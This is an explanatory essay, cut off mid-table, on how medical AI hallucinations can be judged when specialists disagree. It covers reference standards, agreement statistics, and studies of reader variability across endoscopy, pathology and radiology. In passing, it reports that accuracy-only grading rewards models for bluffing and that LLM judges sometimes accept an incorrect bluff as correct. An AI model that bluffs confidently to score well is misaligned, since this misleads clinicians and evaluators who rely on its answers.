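# When experts disagree, what counts as a model hallucinating

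## What does calling an answer a hallucination assume?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that looks plausible but is false or unsupported by the available evidence. Researchers use the word for dates and citations that language models invent, and for similar errors by systems that read, sharpen or generate medical images. To call an output false, someone has to check it against a reference. A birth certificate can confirm a birthday, but in much of medicine the reference is a specialist's opinion, and specialists often disagree about the same image.

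Suppose a colonoscope, a camera that doctors pass through the large bowel, records a flat, pale polyp. One gastroenterologist reads the image as a hyperplastic polyp, which is nearly always harmless. A colleague with the same training reads it as a sessile serrated lesion, which can turn into cancer over some years and should be removed. A model that takes images as input then writes "sessile serrated lesion". The first doctor has grounds to call that a hallucination, but the colleague, who gave the same answer, does not. Any objection the first doctor has to the model's answer applies equally to the colleague's.

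### The choice of reference

Competing definitions of hallucination differ mostly in the standard they use to check an answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) divides any definition into three parts: a reference world (whatever counts as true for the task), the part of that world the model could see, and a conflict policy (a rule for what to believe when sources contradict one another). In summarisation, the reference world is the source document, and the policy is to treat the document as right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that every category in existing taxonomies depends on a relation between the output and a reference. Nobody has written a conflict policy for the disagreement between the two gastroenterologists.

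Clinical note-taking offers a clear example of checking a model's output against a source document. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to compare model-written notes with transcripts of primary care consultations. Two clinicians reviewed each note and labelled a sentence a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. When they disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience decided. The study found 191 hallucinations among 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. This check does not test medical correctness, so a wrong diagnosis passes if the doctor made it during the consultation and the model recorded it faithfully.

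When a model describes a picture, its description has to be checked against the picture instead of a transcript, which is harder because a picture has no sentences to compare with. *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), describes one dataset of this kind, Med-HallMark, which pairs medical images with model-written text. Human experts sorted the text into six levels, from catastrophic hallucination to correct statement, so they were checking it against what they saw in the image. For the polyp, the check would again depend on what the two gastroenterologists saw.

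Xia and colleagues are mainly concerned with images that models make, such as a low-dose PET scan that a model has cleaned up to resemble a full-dose one. They define hallucinations in these images as realistic-looking abnormalities or artefacts that are "factually false when compared to reference scans". The reference scan is a physical measurement of the same patient, so the check depends much less on opinion. Under this deliberately narrow definition, a model that erases a real lesion has made an error but has not hallucinated. They also warn that without the reference scan even expert readers may be fooled, and suggest that disagreement among clinicians could then serve as an extra signal of uncertainty.

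*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example from CT. A model sharpened a scan from an image with a quarter of the original resolution and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient did not have. These errors were evident only when the scan was compared with an image reconstructed from the full measurements. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be impactful or benign for the task at hand. Plausibility depends on who is looking, so the same false output can be a hallucination to a patient and an obvious mistake to a radiologist. The polyp reading is plausible even by a specialist's standard, since a specialist reached it independently, so the only open question is whether it is true.

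For questions about the world at large, evaluators usually check answers against an answer key. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic question answering. The guidelines for one of the competition's datasets count a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but treat a wrong answer expressed with hesitation or an admission of not knowing as only an error. Under that rule, "possibly a serrated lesion, though I am not certain" could be wrong without being a hallucination. The guidelines for the second dataset state no such exemption, and they count a response as hallucinated if a supporting date or citation is wrong, even when the main conclusion is right. The organisers mixed the two datasets in the training material for one of the tasks, so a hedged wrong answer could carry a different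 label depending on which dataset it came from.

Readers can disagree about whether a statement is a hallucination even when the reference is full of numbers. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter describes a system that wrote, in a basketball report, that "the Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Nobody disputed the points on the scoresheet, but some readers called the statement a hallucination and others did not, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two.

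### A line between valid and erroneous outputs

The best-known formal account of hallucination assumes that all such disputes are already settled. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E, so that each string belongs to exactly one set. A language model distributes probability over all the strings, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it places on E. The paper also assumes ideal training data, which contains no strings from E.

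Their central step converts writing into a yes-or-no test. Imagine a pile of statements, half drawn from the training distribution and half drawn at random from E. Use the model as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of the pile that this classifier gets wrong. Then

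err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the model and the training distribution in how much probability each gives to the strings above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small too when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. What remains is a floor: a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will write invalid ones, at a rate of at least about twice its classification error. In the simplest setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

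Every term in the inequality depends on which answers are in V and which are in E. That division is settled for birthdays, but for the polyp, the first gastroenterologist puts "sessile serrated lesion" in E and the second puts it in V. The theorem's algebra works with either division, but the same model then has two error rates, which can differ by as much as the total probability it gives to the answers the two doctors classify differently. The assumption of clean training data also fails if the training text includes conflicting reports from both doctors on images like this one, because the text then contains errors under either division. Counting both readings as valid would make the data clean again, but then neither reading could ever be an error, even if a biopsy later contradicted it.

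Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that some errors cannot be judged from the prompt and response alone, and that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete. In the later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they say that they analyse an abstract set of errors "without adjudicating edge cases", much as one can study the sorting of dog and cat photographs without ruling on a photograph that shows both. This is reasonable in a proof about why errors arise, but the proof cannot establish which disputed answers are errors. Their proposed remedy, a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, can only be applied once someone has decided which answers are wrong.

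### Reference standards

In medical research, the reference standard is whatever a study treats as the correct answer, such as one expert's reading, a panel's verdict, a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is a reporting guideline that a panel of physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians helped to revise. It recommends "reference standard" over "ground truth". According to the guideline, "ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it meant what observers saw directly on the ground instead of by remote sensing. In machine learning it typically means a label that a human expert assigned, and the phrase suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth when the label may be uncertain. The guideline also drops "gold standard", because many economies no longer tie their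 currencies to gold.

Besides changing their vocabulary, researchers who follow the checklist should justify their choice of reference standard, state its likely errors and biases, and give the number and qualifications of the people who labelled the cases. They should also describe how they measured inter-rater variability (different readers disagreeing on the same case) and intra-rater variability (one reader disagreeing with their own earlier reading), and how they resolved discrepancies. Similar requests are now common. The review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* found that 13 of 16 publications required authors to define the reference standard or describe the annotation process.

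A reference standard can be disclosed and still be weak, as with endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *The problem with the ‘truth’* describes how surgery, with or without examination of the tissue, has historically been the reference for diagnosis, though clinicians now recognise its limits and lack a clear replacement. The obvious alternative is to use an expert radiologist's labels, but a model trained on them may learn to reproduce that radiologist's opinion. A claim that such a model hallucinated is only as reliable as the reference used to judge it, so anyone who makes the claim should always name the reference.

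### Measuring agreement

If one reader's opinion is to serve as the standard, it matters how often a second reader would have given the same one. Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two readers coincide. It flatters them when one answer is very common, because they would then coincide often without looking at the images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

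Chance agreement is what would result if each reader kept their own overall rate of each answer but handed the answers out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can fall below 0. Take an invented set of 200 polyps:

| | Reader B: serrated | Reader B: hyperplastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: serrated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Reader A: hyperplastic | 10 | 90 | 100 |
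| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The readers agree on 160 polyps, or 80%. Reader A calls half of all the polyps serrated and reader B calls 40% serrated, so by chance they would both say "serrated" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases and both say "hyperplastic" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now take 200 polyps from a clinic where both readers call nearly everything hyperplastic:

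| | Reader B: serrated | Reader B: hyperplastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: serrated | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Reader A: hyperplastic | 9 | 181 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Agreement rises to 91%, but chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa drops to 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05. The low kappa reflects real disagreement. Of the 19 polyps that at least one reader called serrated, the two readers agreed on only one.

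Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, though, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the readers are poor. If two readers each classify nine polyps in ten correctly, whichever type the polyp is, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of cases whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 when the two types are equally common, but about 0.12 when only 2% of the polyps are serrated. Kappas from populations with very different mixes are therefore hard to compare, and a kappa published without its table is hard to interpret at all.

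Krippendorff's alpha is a closely related measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of readers and with missing readings, and on a graded scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Unbalanced classes are still a problem, and alpha is 0.60 for the first table above and 0.055 for the second.

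For measurements on a continuous scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose polyp sizes have a standard deviation of 6 mm and reading error has a standard deviation of 2 mm. The variances are 36 and 4, so the ICC is 36/40 = 0.9. If the same readers measure polyps whose sizes have a standard deviation of only 1 mm, the ICC falls to 1/5 = 0.2, although their error in millimetres has not changed. A narrow range of cases lowers the ICC, much as a lopsided mix of classes lowers kappa.

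High agreement between annotators also needs careful interpretation. In the HalluScoring dataset that exempts hedged answers, two annotators reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 across the outputs of 17 models. Alansari and colleagues gave the annotators verified answers to compare against, so the kappas measure how consistently two people apply an answer key. They could be just as high if specialists disagreed about the answers in the key.

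### Handing the check to machines

Developers cannot have an expert check every output, so they often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or fact-checks what another model wrote. Kalai and colleagues note that these judges occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. Müller and colleagues add that a judge has the same failure modes as its underlying model and needs to be calibrated against human judgments.

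Developers train a reward model on human judgements, commonly choices between two answers, so that it can score answers nobody has rated. They then train another model to produce answers that score well. This second model learns to produce whatever the original raters treated as correct.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise AI work that they could not judge well on their own. In one such method, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers usually test these methods on questions with known answers, because otherwise they could not tell whether the help had improved the person's verdict.

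## How often do medical specialists disagree?

Medical specialists reading the same image give the same answer almost every time on some questions and only about half the time on others. Researchers measure this consistency by showing the same images to several specialists who cannot see one another's answers, or to the same specialists again after a delay. If a specialist often contradicts their own earlier readings, a model's disagreement with that specialist is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

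### Endoscopy

In a capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a pill-sized camera that films the gut, and a specialist reads the video for bleeding, ulcers, polyps and other abnormalities. *Inter/Intra-Observer Agreement in Video-Capsule Endoscopy* (Cortegoso Valdivia, Deding and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 studies of how well such readings agree. Agreement was good or perfect in only 23% of 479 comparisons between different readers, and in 36% of 75 comparisons between readings by the same reader (the article's discussion section gives 37%).

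These percentages depend on a strict scale. The reviewers counted a kappa as good only at 0.80 or above, while many medical papers describe anything above 0.60 as substantial agreement. The pooled averages do not depend on these labels. When readers sorted findings into categories, kappa averaged 0.46 between different readers and 0.54 when the same reader repeated the assessment. For measurements on a continuous scale, the ICC averaged 0.83 and 0.84 respectively. Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues suggest that measuring quantities leaves less room for subjective judgement, but kappa and the ICC are not directly comparable, and the ICC results showed signs of publication bias. The studies also differed so much in their definitions and purposes that no single average describes agreement in capsule endoscopy well.

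Endoscopists disagree even about the shape of a polyp. The Paris classification separates polyps that protrude, either on a stalk (pedunculated) or without one (sessile), from those that are nearly flat or slightly sunken. In *Large language model for interpreting the Paris classification of colorectal polyps*, Massimi, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed five still frames of each of 100 polyps to three experts and three non-experts, and ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same frames three times. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers.

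| Readers | Average agreement between pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 67.3% | 0.500 |
| Three non-experts | 64.0% | 0.462 |
| Three runs of GPT-4o | 76.7% | 0.522 |

The model's runs agreed with one another slightly better than the experts did, but this comparison favors the model. The human equivalent would be one expert reading the same frames three times, which the study did not include.

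The model's consistency did not make it right. It classed 15 of the 17 polyps with stalks as sessile. The agreement figures already hint at the problem, because the kappa formula can be rearranged to recover the chance agreement:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement is about 35% for the experts and 51% for the model. A figure as high as the model's suggests that a reader gives the same answer most of the time, and by the study's counts GPT-4o answered "sessile" for about 69 of the 100 polyps. A program that always answered "sessile" would agree with itself perfectly and match the reference standard on 49 polyps.

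That reference standard was itself expert opinion. The endoscopists who performed the colonoscopies had classified the polyps, and three outside experts had checked their work. GPT-4o matched the standard on whether a polyp protrudes for 73% of polyps, compared with 75% for the experts and 77% for the non-experts. The model did much worse than the experts at recognising stalked polyps, identifying only 12% of them compared with the experts' 82%.

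Agreement was somewhat better on a yes-or-no question used to help decide whether a patient needs surgery. Tamura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *White Light, Magnifying Endoscopy, Endocytoscopy, and Artificial Intelligence*, asked ten endoscopists whether each of 66 growths had invaded more than 1 mm into the layer beneath the bowel's lining. The endoscopists first saw an ordinary white-light image, then a magnified view, then a view of individual cells, and finally the output of diagnostic software. From the first step to the last, their kappa rose from 0.614 to 0.700 and their accuracy against the pathology report rose from 82.7% to 88.9%.

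Software that shows every reader the same answer can raise agreement even when the answer is wrong, so the gain in accuracy matters more than the gain in agreement. Accuracy was about three points higher with the view of individual cells than with the white-light image, while kappa was slightly lower, at 0.579. Those changes are small, but they show that readers can become more accurate without agreeing more. The study also excluded hyperplastic polyps and sessile serrated lesions, the two diagnoses disputed in the example of the flat, pale polyp.

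### Pathology

A biopsy can settle some disputes over images, but a pathologist has to read it. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. A panel of three specialists in breast pathology had already read all 240 independently and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. The 115 pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings.

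The pathologists did far better on invasive cancer than on atypia. In atypia, cells look abnormal but do not meet the criteria for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. In a related test, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. The last column of the table compares different pathologists' first readings.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
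|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists who had diagnosed atypia repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time when they read the same case again nine months later. If the first reading were the reference standard, nearly half of the second readings would be errors. A model that contradicts one pathologist's diagnosis of atypia is therefore doing what that pathologist often does on a second reading.

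The panel members had trouble with atypia too. Before they met, their separate readings matched their eventual consensus on 80% of the atypia slides, compared with 97% for DCIS. However, the overall result depends little on the panel's choices. On 17 slides, the panel members had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the one most participants gave. When the researchers used the participants' most common diagnosis for those slides instead, agreement barely changed.

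The ASCO Post, an oncology newspaper, reported an analysis of how likely an expert panel would be to confirm a patient's diagnosis, based on the same 6,900 readings. If a pathologist diagnoses DCIS from a single slide, the panel would give a less serious diagnosis about one time in five.

Pathologists also disagree about skin lesions. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight experts to classify 792 suspicious lesions as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, an ordinary mole or something else. The experts had a median of 34 years' experience. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Unanimity is hard to reach with eight people. If each independently gave the standard answer 92% of the time, all eight would give it only about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈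 0.51).

The experts disagreed most about early disease. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 lesions whose final label was non-invasive melanoma. Kappa for that category was 0.428, compared with 0.725 for invasive melanoma and 0.742 for moles. One expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of all the lesions and another in 18.6%, or roughly 37 lesions and 147. No diagnosis won a majority for 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, compared with only 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

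### Radiology

In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 detailed CT scans of the lungs twice. The most consistent radiologist changed their answer on 11 scans, and the least consistent on 21. Between different radiologists, kappa ranged from 0.362 to 0.730. For the repeat readings, the counts are safer to rely on than the reported kappas of 0.482 to 0.829, because the highest kappa is for the radiologist whose readings matched on 54 of 65 scans, and those counts cannot produce an ordinary kappa of 0.829.

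Radiologists' agreement on chest X-rays varies greatly by finding. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two groups of three radiologists checked 1,100 X-rays for six findings. Agreement between individual readers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51 for fractures and for an enlarged heart, 0.44 for cloudy areas in the lung, and 0.37 for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). It was only 0.23 for fluid in the lung tissue and 0.18 for nodules. So if a model reports a nodule and one radiologist sees none, that radiologist's reading alone is weak evidence that the model invented it.

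Studies of tuberculosis show a similar spread. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, readers of X-rays from 674 children in places with little tuberculosis had an ICC of 0.80 for simple fluid around the lung and 0.31 for the broader judgement that the X-ray was consistent with tuberculosis. Among 218 children from places where the disease is common, the figures were 0.59 and 0.29.

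As in the invented polyp example, higher raw agreement can come with a lower kappa. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* compares readings of 240 X-rays. The readers agreed on 82% of them about cavities in the lung, with a kappa of 0.308, and on 71% about abnormalities in the centre of the chest, with a kappa of 0.559.

Specialists also disagree about intermediate grades of disease. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, three readers graded the X-rays of 576 small-scale gold miners for dust disease of the lungs, on a scale from 0 to 3. All three put most of the X-rays in category 0, but one put 16.5% in category 1 and 14.4% in category 2, far more than the others did.

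In lung cancer screening, such differences can change a patient's care. Radiologists grade screening scans using Lung-RADS, which links each category to a recommendation, such as another scan in a year or a prompt biopsy. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 patients whom 29 hospitals had referred to a specialist centre in South Korea. The centre's reading called for different management from the referring hospital's in 30 of the 60 cases, and kappa was 0.30. In 21 of those 30 cases, the recommended follow-up times differed by at least nine months.

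Some of these disagreements could be checked against a final diagnosis, which doctors eventually established in 43 patients. The referring hospitals had flagged 16 of the 18 cancers and cleared 5 of the 25 benign cases, while the specialist centre flagged all 18 cancers and cleared 17 benign cases. The comparison is biased against the referring hospitals, because patients were more likely to reach the centre if their first scan had looked suspicious.

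A radiologist who later read the scans without any clinical information agreed closely with the specialist centre's reports (kappa 0.82). However, this radiologist was one of the three who had written those reports, so part of the agreement may be with their own earlier readings, even though more than six months had passed.

### Models trained on different doctors

Disagreement among doctors can carry over into models trained on their labels. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested this with labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 snapshots of patient data from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot included six pieces of information, among them heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two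 drugs.

The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care database. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less on the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on those who died (0.267).

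If a hospital used such a model to decide who could leave intensive care, the model's recommendations would depend on which consultant had labelled the training data. The model trained on consultant 10's ratings identified the fewest of the patients who left alive, and the models trained on consultant 2's and consultant 4's ratings identified the most.

The consultants' differences probably do not fully explain the disagreement between the models, because 60 examples are very few for training a model. Each model reproduced only 50% to 77% of its own consultant's ratings, so some of the disagreement must come from imperfect learning. The study shows that models trained on different doctors can give different advice, but not how much of the difference came from the doctors.

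### Where agreement is high

Specialists in all three fields agree well on some questions. In *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations*, trainee and staff radiologists checked 694 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed on 91.4% of the scans, with a kappa of 0.81, even though they could answer "indeterminate" as well as yes or no. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed 96.5% of the time.

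Pathologists also agreed with the panel 96% of the time on invasive breast cancer. In the melanoma study, all eight experts agreed on 74 of the 96 thicker invasive tumours, but on only 23 of the 103 thin ones. When a model contradicts a specialist on a question where specialists usually agree, there is much more reason to suspect the model, because other specialists would probably side with their colleague.

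### Test sets and everyday practice

Researchers often fill test sets with difficult cases, because easy ones reveal little about disagreement. Atypia made up 30% of the breast biopsies in the American test, but only about 4% to 10% of those in routine practice. The overall agreement of 75.3% therefore does not measure how often pathologists agree in their everyday work. The 48% agreement on atypia is more useful, though it also comes from selected slides.

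*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* is a more extreme example. In it, 13 breast pathology experts reviewed ten biopsies that a local group of pathologists had been unable to resolve. This kind of test can show that experts struggle with hard cases, but not how common those cases are.

Readers in a test also have less information than they would in a hospital. A pathologist usually sees several slides and can order extra stains or ask a colleague for an opinion. An endoscopist can wash a polyp and look at it from another angle, which is impossible with a still frame.

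Specialists still disagree under more realistic conditions. The melanoma study used consecutive suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals instead of a hand-picked set of difficult ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* describes a study in which a second radiologist checked CT reports. In 10% of reports, the second radiologist made changes that could affect follow-up or further tests but were not expected to alter the diagnosis or treatment. Lauritzen, one of the researchers, attributed these changes mostly to "the varying judgment of different radiologists" and not to clear mistakes.

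Ranking the three specialties by their kappas would also be a mistake, because kappa depends on the mix of cases, the number of categories, whether readers are compared with one another or with a panel, and how the statistic treats near misses. Papers also use different verbal labels for similar kappas. Haggenmüller and colleagues describe their overall kappa of 0.701 as substantial, but it would be only moderate on the scale that Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues used.

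Pathologists sometimes disagree with one another about how to grade prostate cancer. The evidence review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes two studies in which pathologists sorted biopsies into five grades. In one, the median kappa between the pathologists and a panel of three experts was 0.82. In the other, kappas between pairs of specialists ranged from 0.60 to 0.73.

The 0.82 is a quadratic kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing grades 1 and 2 counts one-sixteenth as much as confusing grades 1 and 5. It also measures agreement with a panel, not between individuals. The higher figure therefore does not show that the first group of pathologists was more reliable. Each study also tested a deep learning system. These scored 0.85 and 0.62, but for the same reasons the difference does not show that one system was better.

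## Why do they disagree?

Two specialists can read the same image differently without either making a mistake. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy, a difference between two interpretations, from a diagnostic error, an interpretation that is wrong by an appropriate reference standard. Whether a disagreement involves an error depends on its cause. Common causes in medicine include slips of attention, missing information, vague terms, sharp categories imposed on a continuous scale, and different views of how serious a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. Several can affect the same case.

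### Slips of attention

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. The mass went unreported by 33 of the radiologists, and the swollen lymph nodes by 15. A radiologist who thinks this scan shows no breast mass is wrong about a fact, and would probably admit it as soon as a colleague pointed to the mass.

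Radiologists can look at the right place and still miss what is there. In an earlier experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it. But both experiments gave the radiologists a narrow task, so the miss rates are probably higher than they would be for a radiologist checking a whole scan for any abnormality.

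Slips like these make up a large share of known errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) estimates that in 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors, the radiologist missed something that was visible in retrospect. But signs are easier to see when the reviewer knows the diagnosis. In one study of earlier mammograms from women who had since developed breast cancer, reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw signs of it in 41% of cases, while reviewers who knew saw signs in 75%. Some supposed slips are therefore readings that another careful radiologist would have shared at the time.

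### Missing information

A cloudy area on a chest X-ray could be pneumonia or, after a bad fall, a bruised lung. If nobody tells two radiologists why the patient came to hospital, one may assume an infection and the other an injury. Both may have described the image correctly and reasoned well from what they had, even if one diagnosis turns out to be false.

Extra information often helps less than this example suggests. Brady cites a study in which five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical information and again five months later with it. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, and their agreement improved modestly.

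Travis, Schnell and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Clinical Information on the Assessment of Endoscopic Activity*, found no clear benefit from giving readers clinical information. They asked 40 readers to score videos of the lower bowel for the severity of ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease, on a scale from 0 to 8. Half the readers received a sentence or two about each patient's age, symptoms and history. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly on any of the 40 main videos. Their scores were also almost equally spread out, with a median standard deviation of 0.94 without the information and 0.93 with it. The researchers supplied misleading information with four other videos, which made no significant difference either.

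The scale probably explains much of this result. It covers only the visible blood vessels, bleeding and ulcers, and all the readers had trained on it. A patient's history can change the likely cause of an ulcer, but not whether the video shows one.

### Vague terms

Two endoscopists can see the same small break in the bowel lining, and one can call it an erosion and the other an ulcer. If they have no shared definition of these terms, they may agree about everything in the image and differ only over which word to use. Their dispute resembles the one over "frontcourt" in the basketball report, and a definition could end it.

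Song, Samnani and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Improving Inter-Observer Agreement in Endoscopic Findings with Standardized Terminology*. Three trainee gastroenterologists and one specialist separately labelled 150 endoscopic images. The four then worked out a standard vocabulary together, and the researchers measured agreement again after the images were relabelled. Agreement improved, most of all for naming anatomical landmarks in the oesophagus, stomach and upper small bowel.

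The vocabulary may not explain all of the improvement. The trainees developed it with the specialist whose diagnoses served as the reference, so they may have picked up the specialist's opinions along with the terms. They had also seen the images before, and the study had no comparison group that relabelled the images without the new vocabulary.

Training does not always reduce disagreement. In *Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Pathologists' Assessment Compared to Immunoscore*, pathologists judged by eye whether the density of immune cells in tumour samples was low, intermediate or high. They agreed unanimously on fewer than one sample in ten, both before and after training. The share of samples that received all three ratings rose from 26% to 41% after training. "Intermediate" is a familiar word, but the pathologists still had to decide which densities counted as intermediate.

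### Cut-offs on a continuous scale

Many medical categories divide a quantity that has no natural breaks. Pathologists stain breast cancers for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target, and score the result as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. In *Concordance of HER2-low scoring in breast carcinoma among expert pathologists* (2023), Zaakouk, Quinn and colleagues had 16 specialists score 50 slides. Most of the slides came from the lower categories, where a newer drug had made small differences in score important. All 16 agreed on only three slides, all scored 3+.

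Some of the disagreement was over slides on which about 10% of the cancer cells showed staining, because 10% is the cut-off between scores of 0 and 1+. Suppose one pathologist estimates 9% and another estimates 11%. At least one estimate is wrong, since the percentage is a fact about the slide, but the two doctors nearly agree about the tumour. They still give it different scores, which could affect whether the patient is eligible for the drug.

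Experts sometimes disagree because no rule sets the cut-off between categories. In *Deciphering the Morphology of Motor Evoked Potentials*, five neurologists sorted recordings of muscles' electrical responses into normal and abnormal. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each neurologist's answers. A single measure of the signal's irregularity predicted all five sets of answers well, but the cut-off was different for each neurologist. They seem to have judged the same feature but used different cut-offs. Nothing in a recording shows where the cut-off should be, although some cut-offs could be better than others for a particular purpose, such as predicting later disability.

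If cut-offs cause disagreement, it should be greatest near the middle of a scale and least at the ends. Travis and colleagues found this pattern in ulcerative colitis, where readers' scores varied most for videos rated between 3 and 5 and least for those rated 2 or below or 6 or above. Part of the pattern comes from the scale itself, because nobody can score a video below 0 or above 8. HER2 scores show a similar pattern. *Reproducibility of Immunohistochemical Testing of Estrogen Receptors, Progesterone Receptors* compared ten laboratories in Vietnam and found that 50% of assessments agreed for tumours in the two middle categories, compared with 89% for tumours scored 0 or 3+.

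### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The two gastroenterologists who disagree about the flat, pale polyp might both think there is a 15% chance that it is a serrated lesion. Let p be that chance, M the harm of leaving a serrated lesion in place, and F the harm of removing a harmless polyp. Treating the polyp as serrated does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

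p > F / (F + M)

A doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as an unnecessary removal should act when the probability that a polyp is serrated exceeds 10%. A doctor who considers it only four times as bad should wait until the probability exceeds 20%. At 15%, the first doctor treats the polyp as serrated and the second does not, although they agree about the image. Either could be mistaken about how often removal causes bleeding, but how much that bleeding should count against a possible cancer is partly a question of values.

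Some evidence suggests that doctors differ in this way. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of variation in doctors' decisions. One study looked at how doctors read heart tracings when deciding whether to prepare for an emergency heart procedure, and identified fear of a miss or a false alarm as one source of variation. In another study, on rheumatology, doctors over 56 gave more weight to the risk of infection than younger ones did.

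Doctors can also diagnose a disease more often than their colleagues because they are less skilled at recognising it. *The logic of medical reasoning* cites an estimate that differences in skill explain 44% of the variation in diagnostic decisions about pneumonia. An unusually high number of pneumonia diagnoses therefore cannot show whether a doctor is cautious or has trouble recognising the disease.

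### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, divide it into three kinds. Level noise is variation in how severe or lenient people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. These invented severity scores for four colitis videos show the difference:

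| Reader | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Average |
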